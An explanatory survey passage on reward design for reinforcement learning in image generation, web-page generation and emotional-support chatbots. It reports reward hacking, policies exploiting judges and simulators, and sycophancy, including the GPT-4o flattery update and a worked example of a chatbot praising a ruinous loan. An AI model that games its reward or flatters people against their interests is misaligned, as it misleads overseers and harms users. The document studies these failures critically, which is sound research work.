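Group-relative training needs only the reward model's scores. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Image as Its Own Reward* to train Stable Diffusion 3, an openly available image generator. The generator makes 16 pictures for a prompt, and a reward model scores each finished picture. Training makes the denoising steps behind the above-average pictures more likely and the steps behind the others less likely. Ordinary sampling follows a fixed path once the starting noise is set, which leaves no alternative steps to reinforce, so Flow-GRPO, the method that Mao and colleagues build on, adds randomness during denoising. Every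 step behind a picture gets the same advantage, even if only one of them made the picture good.

Scoring can be expensive, because these generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which they must decode into pixels before HPSv3 can score it. DiNa-LRM scores the latent directly. It also learns from latents with added noise, because its underlying diffusion model was built to read noisy inputs. Noise hides details, so the same gap between two scores should then count for less. If $t$ is the noise level, from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, the model's predicted chance that picture $A$ beats picture $B$ is

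$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2(2t^2 + 0.01)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. A gap of 0.2 gives picture $A$ a 92% chance when both pictures are clean, but only a 60% chance at a noise level of 0.4. In a test of single ReFL updates, DiNa-LRM needed 51% less peak memory than HPSv3.

### Artefacts, strangers and anime

Training with these scores produces pictures with obvious faults. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro-1B, a small image generator, with four rewards: HPS, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, a language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector.

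Each single reward mostly improved the quality it measured. The model trained on HPS made vivid, oversaturated pictures and got worse at placing the right objects in the right positions. The models trained on the detector and the prompt-matching reward made plainer pictures centred on the requested objects, and their aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours remained unrealistic.

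All four rewards also led to structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one as clean and the other as having an artefact. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, hardly better than guessing. The older aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%, so training on it could push a generator towards artefacts. ImageReward did best of the existing scorers, at 68%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, since it still detects a bent racket as a racket.

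These figures help explain why an ensemble only partly helps. Combining HPS and the detector can offset each one's biases about colour and content. But neither reliably identifies distorted objects, so their combined score doesn't either, and Anna could get a glowing blue bicycle with handlebars growing out of its saddle.

Liu and colleagues found two subtler problems when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 for a long time with DiNa-LRM as the reward. The generator began adding unrequested people, and it drifted towards an anime or illustrated style unless the prompt specified realism. The team noticed that DiNa-LRM tended to score pictures with people higher. PickScore, which was not part of the reward, rose with DiNa-LRM's score early in training but later stalled or fell.

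A stranger beside the bicycle may be beautifully drawn, so a check for distorted objects wouldn't catch him. Liu and colleagues report that their scorer favours an attractive picture with small departures from the prompt over a plainer one that follows it exactly. They recommend combining the scorer with a separate measure of how closely the picture follows the prompt. They also found that penalties for drifting from the original model delayed reward hacking.

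### A reward that detects artefacts

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, asks a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. They left the model's weights alone and used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording of the question automatically. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}.$$

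If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75. ArtifactReward scored 80% on the 202 pairs. The team then added it to each of the training rewards and tested the resulting generators on WISE, a benchmark that scores realism and aesthetics separately:

| Training reward | Realism alone | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics alone | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
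|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Realism rose in every case. The aesthetics score fell when the reward included HPS and otherwise rose or stayed level. HPS may have raised the aesthetics score partly through unrealistic colours, which ArtifactReward discouraged, or adding a second reward may just have weakened the influence of HPS. The benchmark's overall score rose in all four cases, but aesthetics makes up only 10% of that score, while consistency with the prompt makes up 70%.

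### A reward learned from reference pictures

Mao and colleagues noticed that existing scorers gave many excellent pictures low scores. Instead of adding a detector for one kind of fault, they keep correcting the scorer during training:

1. For each prompt, another image generator, Qwen-Image, makes eight reference pictures.
2. Stable Diffusion 3 trains on PickScore in the group-relative way.
3. When its pictures score higher on average than the references, the team treats this as a sign of hacking. PickScore then trains to score the references higher and the generator's pictures lower.
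4. The generator continues training on the corrected scorer.

Ordinary training raised the PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, and the adversarial version reached 22.78. Twelve expert evaluators compared the pictures in pairs and preferred the adversarial version's image quality 70% of the time. Limiting drift from the original model instead removed most of the gain, holding the score to 21.84.

Evaluators preferred the aesthetics of the generator trained with the corrected PickScore to the original's in 72.6% of comparisons, but its image quality tended to suffer. The team therefore replaced PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINO, a vision model trained on unlabeled pictures. The classifier learns to tell reference pictures from generated ones by looking at both the whole picture and random patches of it. The generator trained with this classifier beat the original on aesthetics 72.4%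 of the time without losing quality or fidelity, and it beat the one trained with ordinary PickScore on quality 93.5% of the time. A set of 200 reference pictures worked about as well as a much larger one.

But a classifier that separates references from other pictures doesn't necessarily detect quality. Qwen-Image made the references, so the reward trains Stable Diffusion 3 to produce images like Qwen-Image's, including any quirks. With anime pictures or science-fiction scenes as references, the same method trained the generator to produce those styles instead.

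So the method passes on the taste of whoever chose the references. This could be an advantage over pooled preferences, because a developer can pick a coherent collection and explain the choice. Mao and colleagues' generator was deliberately taught to produce anime, while Liu and colleagues' generator drifted towards it because of an unintended bias.

### A layered reward for web pages

A reward for web pages can measure some qualities exactly and leave only the rest to judges. Choubey and colleagues use a five-layer reward of this kind in their October 2026 preprint. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to edit and build a page in up to 20 turns. The model can read a text report on headings, sizes and overflowing elements, but it can't see the page.

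1. **Hard gates.** The page must build and display without errors, contain a reasonable amount of material and pass checks against cheating. A repair must also not damage anything that was fine before. A page that fails any gate gets no reward.
2. **Measured features.** A program opens the page at four screen widths and measures properties such as the contrast between text and background, or whether the spacing follows a regular scale.
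3. **Rubric judges.** Two language models mark the page against criteria for the particular request. One reads the code and the measurements, and the other sees a screenshot. They don't mark anything that the program can measure.
4. **Comparison within the group.** The eight pages for one prompt meet in a small tournament, and each earns its share of wins.
5. **An expert panel.** Three to five senior designers compare pages without knowing where they came from. Their choices never enter the reward, but they decide which signals from the lower layers may.

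The final reward is

$$R = G \cdot \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k S_k - P\Big),$$

where $G$ is 1 if the page passes every gate and 0 otherwise, each $S_k$ is a score with weight $w_k$, and $P$ is a penalty for padding the page and using extra turns. The preprint works through one page written from a brief:

| Part of the reward | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests (13 of 14 passed) | 0.93 | 0.1 | 0.093 |
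| Measured features | 0.89 | 0.3 | 0.267 |
| Rubric judges | 0.76 | 0.3 | 0.228 |
| Comparison with the other seven pages | 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.201 |
| Length and extra turns | | | −0.020 |

The page passes every gate, so its reward is 0.093 + 0.267 + 0.228 + 0.201 − 0.020 = 0.77. If it had failed to build, the reward would be 0, whatever the other scores.

The tournament is the coarsest part of the reward. It has 12 comparisons among eight pages, so each page is compared three times, and a score of 0.67 means two wins out of three. One mistaken verdict would change the reward by 0.1, which is more than the functional tests contribute in total. Comparing every pair of pages would reduce that effect but require 28 comparisons, more than twice as many.

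In many of the training tasks, the policy has to repair a damaged page. A program takes a good page and damages one aspect of it, for example by scrambling the headings or weakening the contrast. The policy is given a description of the symptom and has to fix the problem. A hidden check tests whether the fault is gone, so any sound repair earns full credit, even if it doesn't restore the original code. This gives the team a large supply of design tasks with fairly definite answers.

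### How a signal gets into the reward

Each candidate signal must pass four tests. It must score the experts' preferred page higher in at least 85% of the pairs they have compared, excluding pairs with nearly equal scores. In at least 90% of cases, its score must fall when someone damages the relevant feature and recover when they repair it. In trap pairs, which match a page built to exploit the signal with a page the experts like, it may score the exploiting page higher at most 20% of the time. It must also give the same result at least 90% of the time when the page is displayed or judged again.

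Seven of the 16 measured signals passed: contrast, spacing scale, type scale, consistent components, hierarchy, behaviour on different screens, and accessibility. Those that failed included line length, colour palette, alignment and the prominence of the main button. Six of the ten rubric dimensions passed. The three that failed were the page's wording, persuasiveness and craft, and the team had too few pairs to test whether a page follows a named artistic direction.

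The thresholds are less exact than they look because the team had only 240 pairs in total, and it had calculated that it needed 385 per criterion. Even if all 240 applied to a single signal, a measured agreement of 85% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.5 points, so some signals near a threshold could have passed or failed by chance.

The protocol can also admit a measure but reject the one meant to stop a policy from exploiting it. A page can score well on spacing scale by using the same gap everywhere, which makes it hard to see which elements belong together. A measure of proximity was meant to catch this. Spacing scale passed the four tests but proximity did not, so the reward kept spacing scale without its intended safeguard. The rubric judges or the tournament might still penalise such a page, but a developer should check which safeguards pass the tests.

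During training, the system also compares the judges' scores with those of experts or a held-out judge. If the judges' scores for one kind of task rise while the other scores stay flat, the system removes that task for human review. This is the usual test for over-optimisation, applied separately to each kind of task.

### What the layered reward achieved

An index of six design measures rose from 0.598 to 0.700 on types of task that the policy hadn't trained on. Experts preferred the trained model's pages to the original's in 60% of 400 comparisons (95% interval 55% to 65%), which just met the target the team had set in advance.

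About half of this improvement was possible without training, since using an optimiser to rewrite the original model's prompt raised the index to 0.650. Experts preferred the trained model's pages to those from the improved prompt in 55% of 200 comparisons, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the tools it used to check its pages, the trained model had an index of 0.654, about the same as a model trained to write pages in one go. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to inspect and revise its work more than to design well at the first attempt.

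Distinctiveness, which measures how much pages for different briefs differ, fell slightly from 0.470 to 0.454. The improved prompt, which asked the model to commit to an explicit direction, raised it to 0.532. The signals that detect generic pages could not enter the reward through the agreement test, because they measure difference and not quality. In tasks that ask for a particular artistic direction, judges supplied 80% of the reward, and Choubey and colleagues think this favoured the judges' average taste.

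### Rewards that look at the page and click on it

Choubey and colleagues' policy receives text about its page, and most of its measured reward comes from code. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, use general-purpose models for more of the judging. They train their AesCoder models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on the verdicts of three agents. The first checks the page's syntax. The second uses GPT-5 to score a screenshot on its visual elements, layout and fit with the instructions. The third uses GPT-4o to plan a few actions, such as pressing a button, then carries them out and awards a point for each one that works.

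Scores were higher when the reward included the screenshot and the clicking. When a judge scored only the code, the 4-billion-parameter model reached about 79.0 for static design and 0.71 for interaction on OpenDesign, the team's benchmark. With all three agents, it reached 81.9 and 1.04. But OpenDesign uses the same judging agents as the reward, so it partly measures how well the model learned to score well with those particular judges. The same caution applies to AesCoder's narrow lead on static design over GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which both scored about 81. People also preferred AesCoder's pages to those of two larger open models, which is more independent evidence.

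The benchmark's judge agreed well with people before anyone trained against it. Ten evaluators compared 200 pairs of pages. Two evaluators agreed with each other 68.7% of the time, and the GPT judge agreed with people 80.9% of the time. By the earlier calculation for two-way choices, a judge that always followed the majority view would agree with these evaluators about 81% of the time. The comparison is only approximate because the evaluators could also declare ties, but the judge seems to have been close to the highest agreement possible.

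A judge like this can still favor a narrow range of styles. Its instructions for visual elements include checking for modern features such as lighting, transparency and gradients, so it might mark down a plain memorial page in black type on white, even if the page suited Anna perfectly.

Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *WebGen-R1*, apply their checks in sequence to save money. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, fills in a ready-made template for a website with several pages. A site that breaks the template's rules or doesn't build gets 0, and no judge looks at it. For the rest, the reward is

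$$R = s_{\text{vis}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{func}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{cot}},$$

where $s_{\text{vis}}$ is GPT-4o's score for the screenshots, from 0 to 5. The other two scores are 0 or 1: $s_{\text{func}}$ is 1 if the site runs without errors, and $s_{\text{cot}}$ is 1 if the model wrote out its reasoning in the required format. An error therefore costs as much as a drop of 0.1 in the visual score.

The share of sites that displayed properly rose from 31% to 96%, and the share that passed all the functional checks for their task rose from under 2% to 29%. WebGen-R1 also had the highest aesthetic score of the models compared, at 3.94. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 3.90, but 58% of its sites passed all their checks, so the aesthetic score was a poor guide to whether a site worked. GPT-4o also gave the aesthetic scores in the final test, so the improvement in display is more trustworthy than the aesthetic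 result.

To check the reward against human opinion, three experienced front-end developers rated 101 sites. Their ratings correlated strongly with the reward (0.76), which accounts for about 58% of the variation in the ratings. But the developers rated functionality as well as visual appeal, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the reward tracks beauty alone. A judge that can separate broken sites from working ones may also be unable to rank two good ones, which it has to do late in training.

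*UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a 9-billion-parameter model that receives a screenshot of an existing page and writes code to reproduce it. A judge compares two attempts with the target and picks the closer one. The paper avoids absolute scores for much the same reasons as Pref-GRPO, and also because a vision-language model's absolute scores depend on the wording of the prompt.

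An attempt that fails to display earns −1. A revision that looks less like the target than the earlier draft earns 0. Every other attempt earns 1 point, plus 1 for each win and half a point for each tie. If one of four first drafts fails to display and the judge ranks the other three without ties, the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and −1. The judge's comparisons took only 2.2% of the training time; writing and displaying the pages took far longer.

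The check against the earlier draft solves a problem Choubey and colleagues encountered. In their revision tasks, an unchanged page could score 0.46, above the 0.40 limit they set for making no changes, because it sometimes ranked above revisions that made the page worse. They propose scoring the improvement instead.

UI2Code^N, though, trains for fidelity rather than beauty, so the best attempt at an ugly target page is an accurate copy of it. The target also makes the comparison manageable, since "which of these looks more like the screenshot?" has a much firmer answer than "which of these looks better?"

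### Can taste be made checkable?

Developers can take automated checking furthest with slides, because a slide has a fixed frame and a program can detect text that runs over the edge or boxes that overlap. One slide-making system uses five rule-based measures and no learned critic, so the policy has no judge to exploit, whereas AesCoder relies on GPT-5. But a memorial slideshow of twelve white slides, each with one line of dark text, can pass every check of this kind without being beautiful.

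The layered reward is a better test of the claim, because its signals had to match expert choices 85% of the time to be included. Its evidence covers faults that designers recognise consistently, such as weak contrast or a page that breaks on a phone. This is useful because many machine-made pages have such faults, and removing them was probably part of why the experts preferred the trained model's pages. But the 85% requirement also favours the parts of design that are least a matter of taste. The designers in *DesignPref* agreed with each other on only 62.4% of pairs, and a signal that captures something on which designers are divided will rarely meet the requirement.

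The two layers that address taste, the judges and the tournament, are learned preferences rather than checks with definite answers, and they have the weaknesses that Hong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found in image scorers. Visible faults in a picture may one day be as easy to detect as weak contrast on a web page, but whether to use a photograph or a drawing will remain a matter of taste.

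But once somebody has made that choice, a reward can test whether the model follows it. Choubey and colleagues suggest including signals of distinctiveness in the reward by asking whether a page follows the direction in its brief, instead of whether experts agree that it is better. No panel could settle whether Tomas's memorial page should be sober black and white or the bright blue of his bicycle. If Anna chooses the blue, a judge can check whether the page uses it throughout or falls back on the purple gradient and the three rounded boxes.

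## Emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence means reading how someone feels, choosing a reply that fits, and serving that person's interests. Several easier targets resemble it. A warm reply can miss the point, for example by comforting somebody who wanted help with a decision. Agreement can be kind when the person is right, but cowardly when they are wrong. A reply can sound human and still be tactless, because people often are. High engagement doesn't show that the conversations help, since somebody who feels better may close the app.

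### Praise for a ruinous plan

Suppose Anna writes to a chatbot a month after her father's funeral. Tomorrow she will sign a loan against her house to reopen Tomas's old bicycle workshop. The repayments will be 2,000 euros a month, and the workshop never earned more than 900. She asks the chatbot to tell her that it's a wonderful idea. The policy writes two replies:

- **Reply A** calls the plan a beautiful way to honour Tomas and tells Anna that he would be proud of her.
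- **Reply B** acknowledges how much the workshop means to her, points out that the repayments are more than twice what it ever earned, and asks whether she could wait a week before signing.

Reply A will please Anna tonight, and reply B may save her house. Which one scores higher depends on the reward:

| Possible reward | Likely winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's rating straight after reading | A | She asked for praise |
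| Whether she writes back within ten minutes | Unclear | A invites her to share more, but B asks her a question |
| A simulated Anna who secretly wants praise | A | It meets her hidden goal |
| A simulated Anna who secretly wants criticism | B | It meets her hidden goal |
| Her mood compared with her mood after other replies | A | It still pleases her more than B does |
| A judge of human-likeness | Neither | A friend could have written either |
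| Criteria that penalise false reassurance | B | A ignores the repayments |
| Her finances a year later | B | It may have persuaded her to wait |

### RLVER's simulated users

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, use a simulated user's mood as the reward. One conversation works like this:

1. **Inventing a person.** A language model writes a character with a job, habits and a way of speaking, plus a detailed account of what is troubling them. The character also has a hidden goal for the conversation, which it must not reveal.
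2. **Replying.** The policy answers the character's message. Its instructions give it the aim of improving a friend's mood or making the friendship closer.
3. **Updating the mood.** The simulator works out what the reply meant, whether it suits the hidden goal and how the character would feel. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
4. **Continuing.** The simulator writes the character's next message in a mood that matches the new score.
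5. **Ending.** At 100, the character says thank you and goodbye. At a very low score, the character walks out. Otherwise, the conversation ends when it reaches a limit on turns. The final score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on another 100. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, played the users.

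There were eight hidden goals, each about equally common. In 66 of the training scenarios, the character wants the policy to agree that they did nothing wrong, and in 57 they want sincere praise for what they did, so about a quarter of the simulated users reward agreement or praise. Another 66 want a critical analysis of the problem and would reward something like reply B. Training therefore rewards the policy for working out what each character wants. But the scoring instructions concern the character's feelings and goals, not whether the character was actually at fault.

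### What the training changed

The team compared group-relative training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm that compares a reward with a learned estimate of what to expect. They also trained each version with and without a written plan before every reply. The table shows average emotion scores in emotional-support conversations and in everyday chat, which wasn't part of the training:

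| Model | Plans before replying | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | No | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO | No | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| Group-relative | No | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| Group-relative | Yes | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | – | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 82.4 | 83.3 |

With the best version, the share of support conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The small model nearly matched GPT-4o in emotional support but scored almost 19 points lower in everyday chat, so only part of the skill carried over. Its score fell from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test and from 70.4 to 68.6 for following instructions.

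Planning helped with both algorithms. A language model judging the PPO versions rated the one with planning higher for empathy and insight, but the one without planning higher for practical solutions. It is less clear which algorithm is better. The paper gives the group-relative version with planning a score of 72.0 in its main results and 77.7 elsewhere. On a sample of 30 test conversations, that version scored 83.8, ahead of PPO's 79.7.

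The replies also came to include more praise and more of what Wang and colleagues call "deep empathy", which rose about eightfold in the best version. Advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. However, their category of deep empathy includes agreeing with the person's view and telling a story from the supporter's own life, which a chatbot doesn't have. A policy that had learned to flatter would also praise and agree more. Distinguishing empathy from flattery would require test cases like Anna's, in which praise conflicts with the person's interests.

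### In what sense is the score verifiable?

The "VE" in RLVER stands for "verifiable emotion". The team calls the emotion verifiable because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the character, the conversation and the goal. If a reply lowers the score by eight points, a developer can read the character's "inner thoughts" to find out why, and can repeat the calculation.

RLVER's reward can be repeatable and still be consistently wrong, because it has no known solution to check against, as a mathematics verifier does. It relies on DeepSeek-V3's estimate of how an invented person would feel. Another model, or the same model with a reworded prompt, might give a different estimate. The reward is therefore a judge's score, with the biases that such scores have.

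The simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy in individual replies. This suggests that the simulator can rank ordinary chatbots, but a policy trained against it may learn ways to raise its scores that ordinary chatbots don't use. DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, so the rise to 79.2 doesn't rule this out. The team did find that longer replies, a common way to inflate scores, didn't explain the increase.

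### The emotion advantage

A raw emotion score depends partly on luck, because some people are harder to cheer up than others. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) deal with this by rewarding a reply for doing better than other replies to the same message. They train systems that help people find and book things. The policy writes several replies to each message, and a simulated customer reacts to each one. A positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The *emotion advantage* is the usual group-relative advantage, calculated from these values.

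Suppose a policy writes four possible apologies for a booking that fell through, and one leaves the customer neutral while the other three leave them annoyed. The emotion scores are 0, −1, −1 and −1, so the best apology has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. The policy gets strong credit for the best apology even though it doesn't make the customer happy.

Booking systems also allow a test that emotional-support chatbots don't, because the simulator can check whether customers got what they came for. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, each based on 3,000 simulated conversations:

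| Reward | Tasks completed | Average emotion (−1 to 1) | Facts omitted or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Task success | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Both | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Training on the emotion reward alone made the simulated customers happier while fewer of them got what they wanted. This is Anna's problem on a small scale. But when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a weaker model for this task, the emotion reward alone raised task success from 47.5% to 49.8%. Both models had their highest task success when trained on the two rewards together.

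### Echo-N1's empathy reward

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) trained a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters. The empathy reward compares each reply with a fixed reference reply that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. *Echo-N1* used references that had scored three out of five, so that they would be decent but beatable. A generative reward model infers from the conversation what the user needs, then decides which reply meets that need better. The policy earns 1 if its reply is chosen and 0 otherwise.

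The team chose to infer people's needs because they doubt that people can report them. Someone who says they like enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical help during a stressful week. A judge that infers needs could in principle prefer reply B even though Anna asked for reply A. But it could also misread her, and nobody asks the real Anna whether it did.

The policy earns a separate reward for human-likeness when another trained judge classifies its reply as human-written. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than guessing at this task, with 42% to 51% accuracy, while the trained judges reached about 90%. One version of the judge saw only the reply, and the policy learned to write natural-sounding messages that didn't follow from the conversation. The team therefore used a version that also sees the conversation. That version correctly classified only 31% of a set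 of known tricks, compared with 91% for the version it replaced, so the policy may have had other ways to exploit it.

The team also tried a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters. It picked the better reply in 98% of test comparisons, while the generative model scored 93% under a stricter rule that required the right choice in both orders. But the policy trained on the scalar scores soon wrote the longest replies allowed. Training with the generative model stayed stable, though that run also included the human-likeness reward, so the type of reward model may not be the only reason. Comparing replies with a reference delayed the collapse with the scalar model from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test is evidently a poor guide to how stable training with it will be.

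In the team's own test, which uses 30 simulated people with difficult problems, the original model succeeded with none and Echo-N1 with 14. With so few cases, Echo-N1's true success rate could plausibly be between 30% and 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the reference replies for training, also judged these conversations, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences.

Echo-N1 also did worse than the original model on a test of remembering a conversation and reasoning about it, scoring 34.5% compared with 45.5%. The percentages suggest the test had 55 questions, so this is a drop from 25 correct answers to 19. The drop matters because a companion that forgets what users tell it will struggle to serve their interests. Zhang and colleagues blame the supervised training, largely on role-play, that came before reinforcement learning.

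### Do simulated users behave like people?

RLVER's standard simulator plays a user who is fairly easy to please. RLVER tested it on a set of supportive replies, and the user's mood improved after 52.4% of them. The user often responded well to general encouragement that had little to do with their hidden goal, so a policy can earn reward with generic comfort. In a stricter version, the user revealed less and wanted their goal addressed, and their mood improved after 33.1% of replies.

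Training with the stricter simulator produced a worse policy than training with the standard one. The PPO version with planning scored 66.4 on the ordinary test after training with the strict simulator, compared with 79.2 after the standard one. Even on a test that used the strict simulator, it scored 44.7 compared with 59.6. This is probably because a weak policy seldom earns points from a reserved user, so it learns little. Developers may need to start with easy simulated users and make them harder as the policy improves.

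None of this shows how real people would respond. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and ambiguity, and gave more positive feedback on the service than people did. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants were worse at simulating users. They instead trained a model on the human side of real conversations. When this model played the user in place of an ordinary assistant, GPT-4o's success on mathematics and coding tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

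Assistant training is a plausible cause, because it rewards clear and helpful messages, while people are vague, change their minds and give up. Neither study concerned emotional support, but a simulated mourner that behaves like an assistant would probably be too easy to console, and the policy would be rewarded for replies that might not console a real person.

Another weakness is that the same model plays the person and scores the replies. Zhang and colleagues criticise RLVER's simulator for this, since a model with access to the success criteria can steer the conversation towards meeting them. In their own test, one model plays the person without access to the criteria, and another scores the replies. This removes one source of inflated scores, but language models still fill both roles. The problem also extends beyond companionship, since Li and colleagues use simulated people to train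 research agents to work with humans.

### Engagement as a reward

Using real users' behaviour avoids the problem of realism. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of a test's time periods in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all.

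Developers can't train directly on such figures, because they exist only after thousands of people have used a finished model. Meta therefore worked in cycles. In each cycle, trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, a reward model learned from their choices, and the policy trained on its scores. Meta then gave the new version to some users for a week and compared them with users of the old one. It also trained models to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. These signals were noisy, so the team used them only to select good replies for the policy to imitate.

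Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, which left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%. An earlier warning sign was that the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% of those based on internal conversations. The team concluded that the policy had over-optimised the reward, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

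That safeguard keeps a flawed reward model from reducing engagement, but it can't protect people if engagement is the wrong goal. RLVER gives the policy full reward when its simulated user feels completely better and says goodbye, whereas Meta's ten-minute signal would count the same goodbye as a failure.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This diagnosis is informed but unproven, because OpenAI didn't report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

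OpenAI's automatic tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same short-term approval as the new reward.

### Warmth, reliability and what flattery does to people

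The GPT-4o update changed many things at once, so controlled studies are better evidence about warmth. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write more warmly. According to the abstract, the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks such as answering medical questions and responding to conspiracy theories. The warm models also endorsed more of people's false beliefs, especially when the person sounded sad. Training models to sound colder didn't have the same effect, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, was responsible.

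Standard capability tests barely showed the difference. RLVER used tests of this kind to check for side effects, so the small losses it found in mathematics and instruction-following don't show whether its model became less truthful with people in distress. However, the warm models were trained by imitation rather than with an emotion reward, so the result may not fully apply to models trained with one.

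Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how sycophantic models affect users in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a less agreeable model. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

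The experiments measured people's intentions but not their behaviour in the following weeks. Still, the result is a concern for anyone who uses ratings, trust or return visits as a reward, because all three were higher for the replies that made people less willing to reconcile. The 66 RLVER scenarios in which somebody wants to hear that they did nothing wrong invite the same kind of reply.

### Is momentary satisfaction the wrong target?

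The argument against rewarding how people feel right after a reply goes as follows:

1. Emotional support should serve a person's interests over time.
2. A reply that pleases somebody now can damage those interests.
3. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including in the cases where pleasing and helping conflict.
4. So a policy that trains hard enough on momentary satisfaction will learn to please people at their own expense.

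Such conflicts are rare. Most sad conversations involve no ruinous loan, and feeling better is a large part of what the person needs, which explains why an emotion reward can improve a clumsy model so much. But suppose agreement is harmless in nineteen conversations and disastrous in the twentieth. If it raises the score in all twenty, training on that score won't teach the policy to stop agreeing in the twentieth.

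The first premise also raises the question of who decides what Anna's interests are, since she may value a year in her father's workshop more than her house. An assistant can serve her interests without stopping her. Reply B leaves the choice to her and makes sure she has seen the numbers. It also gives a warning she didn't request, and whether that is appropriate depends partly on when an assistant should act unasked.

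Developers could respond to the argument by rewarding **delayed outcomes**, but a year is too long to wait during training, and many other things affect how Anna's year turns out. To shorten the wait, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) used a language model to simulate the consequences of advice before collecting feedback on it. In a study with real people, policies trained this way helped them reach their goals better than policies trained on immediate feedback. The advice concerned matters such as shopping, where consequences are much easier to simulate than those of grief or debt.

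**Expert ratings** could also help, since a counsellor can see that reply A is dangerous even if Anna can't, but they are hard to scale. Psychologists helped Zhang and colleagues write instructions for a prompted judge. It worked reasonably well but used thousands of tokens per verdict, which made it too slow and expensive for training, so the team trained its own reward model instead. An expert's opinion is also still a prediction about what will help, and someone would have to follow real people to check it.

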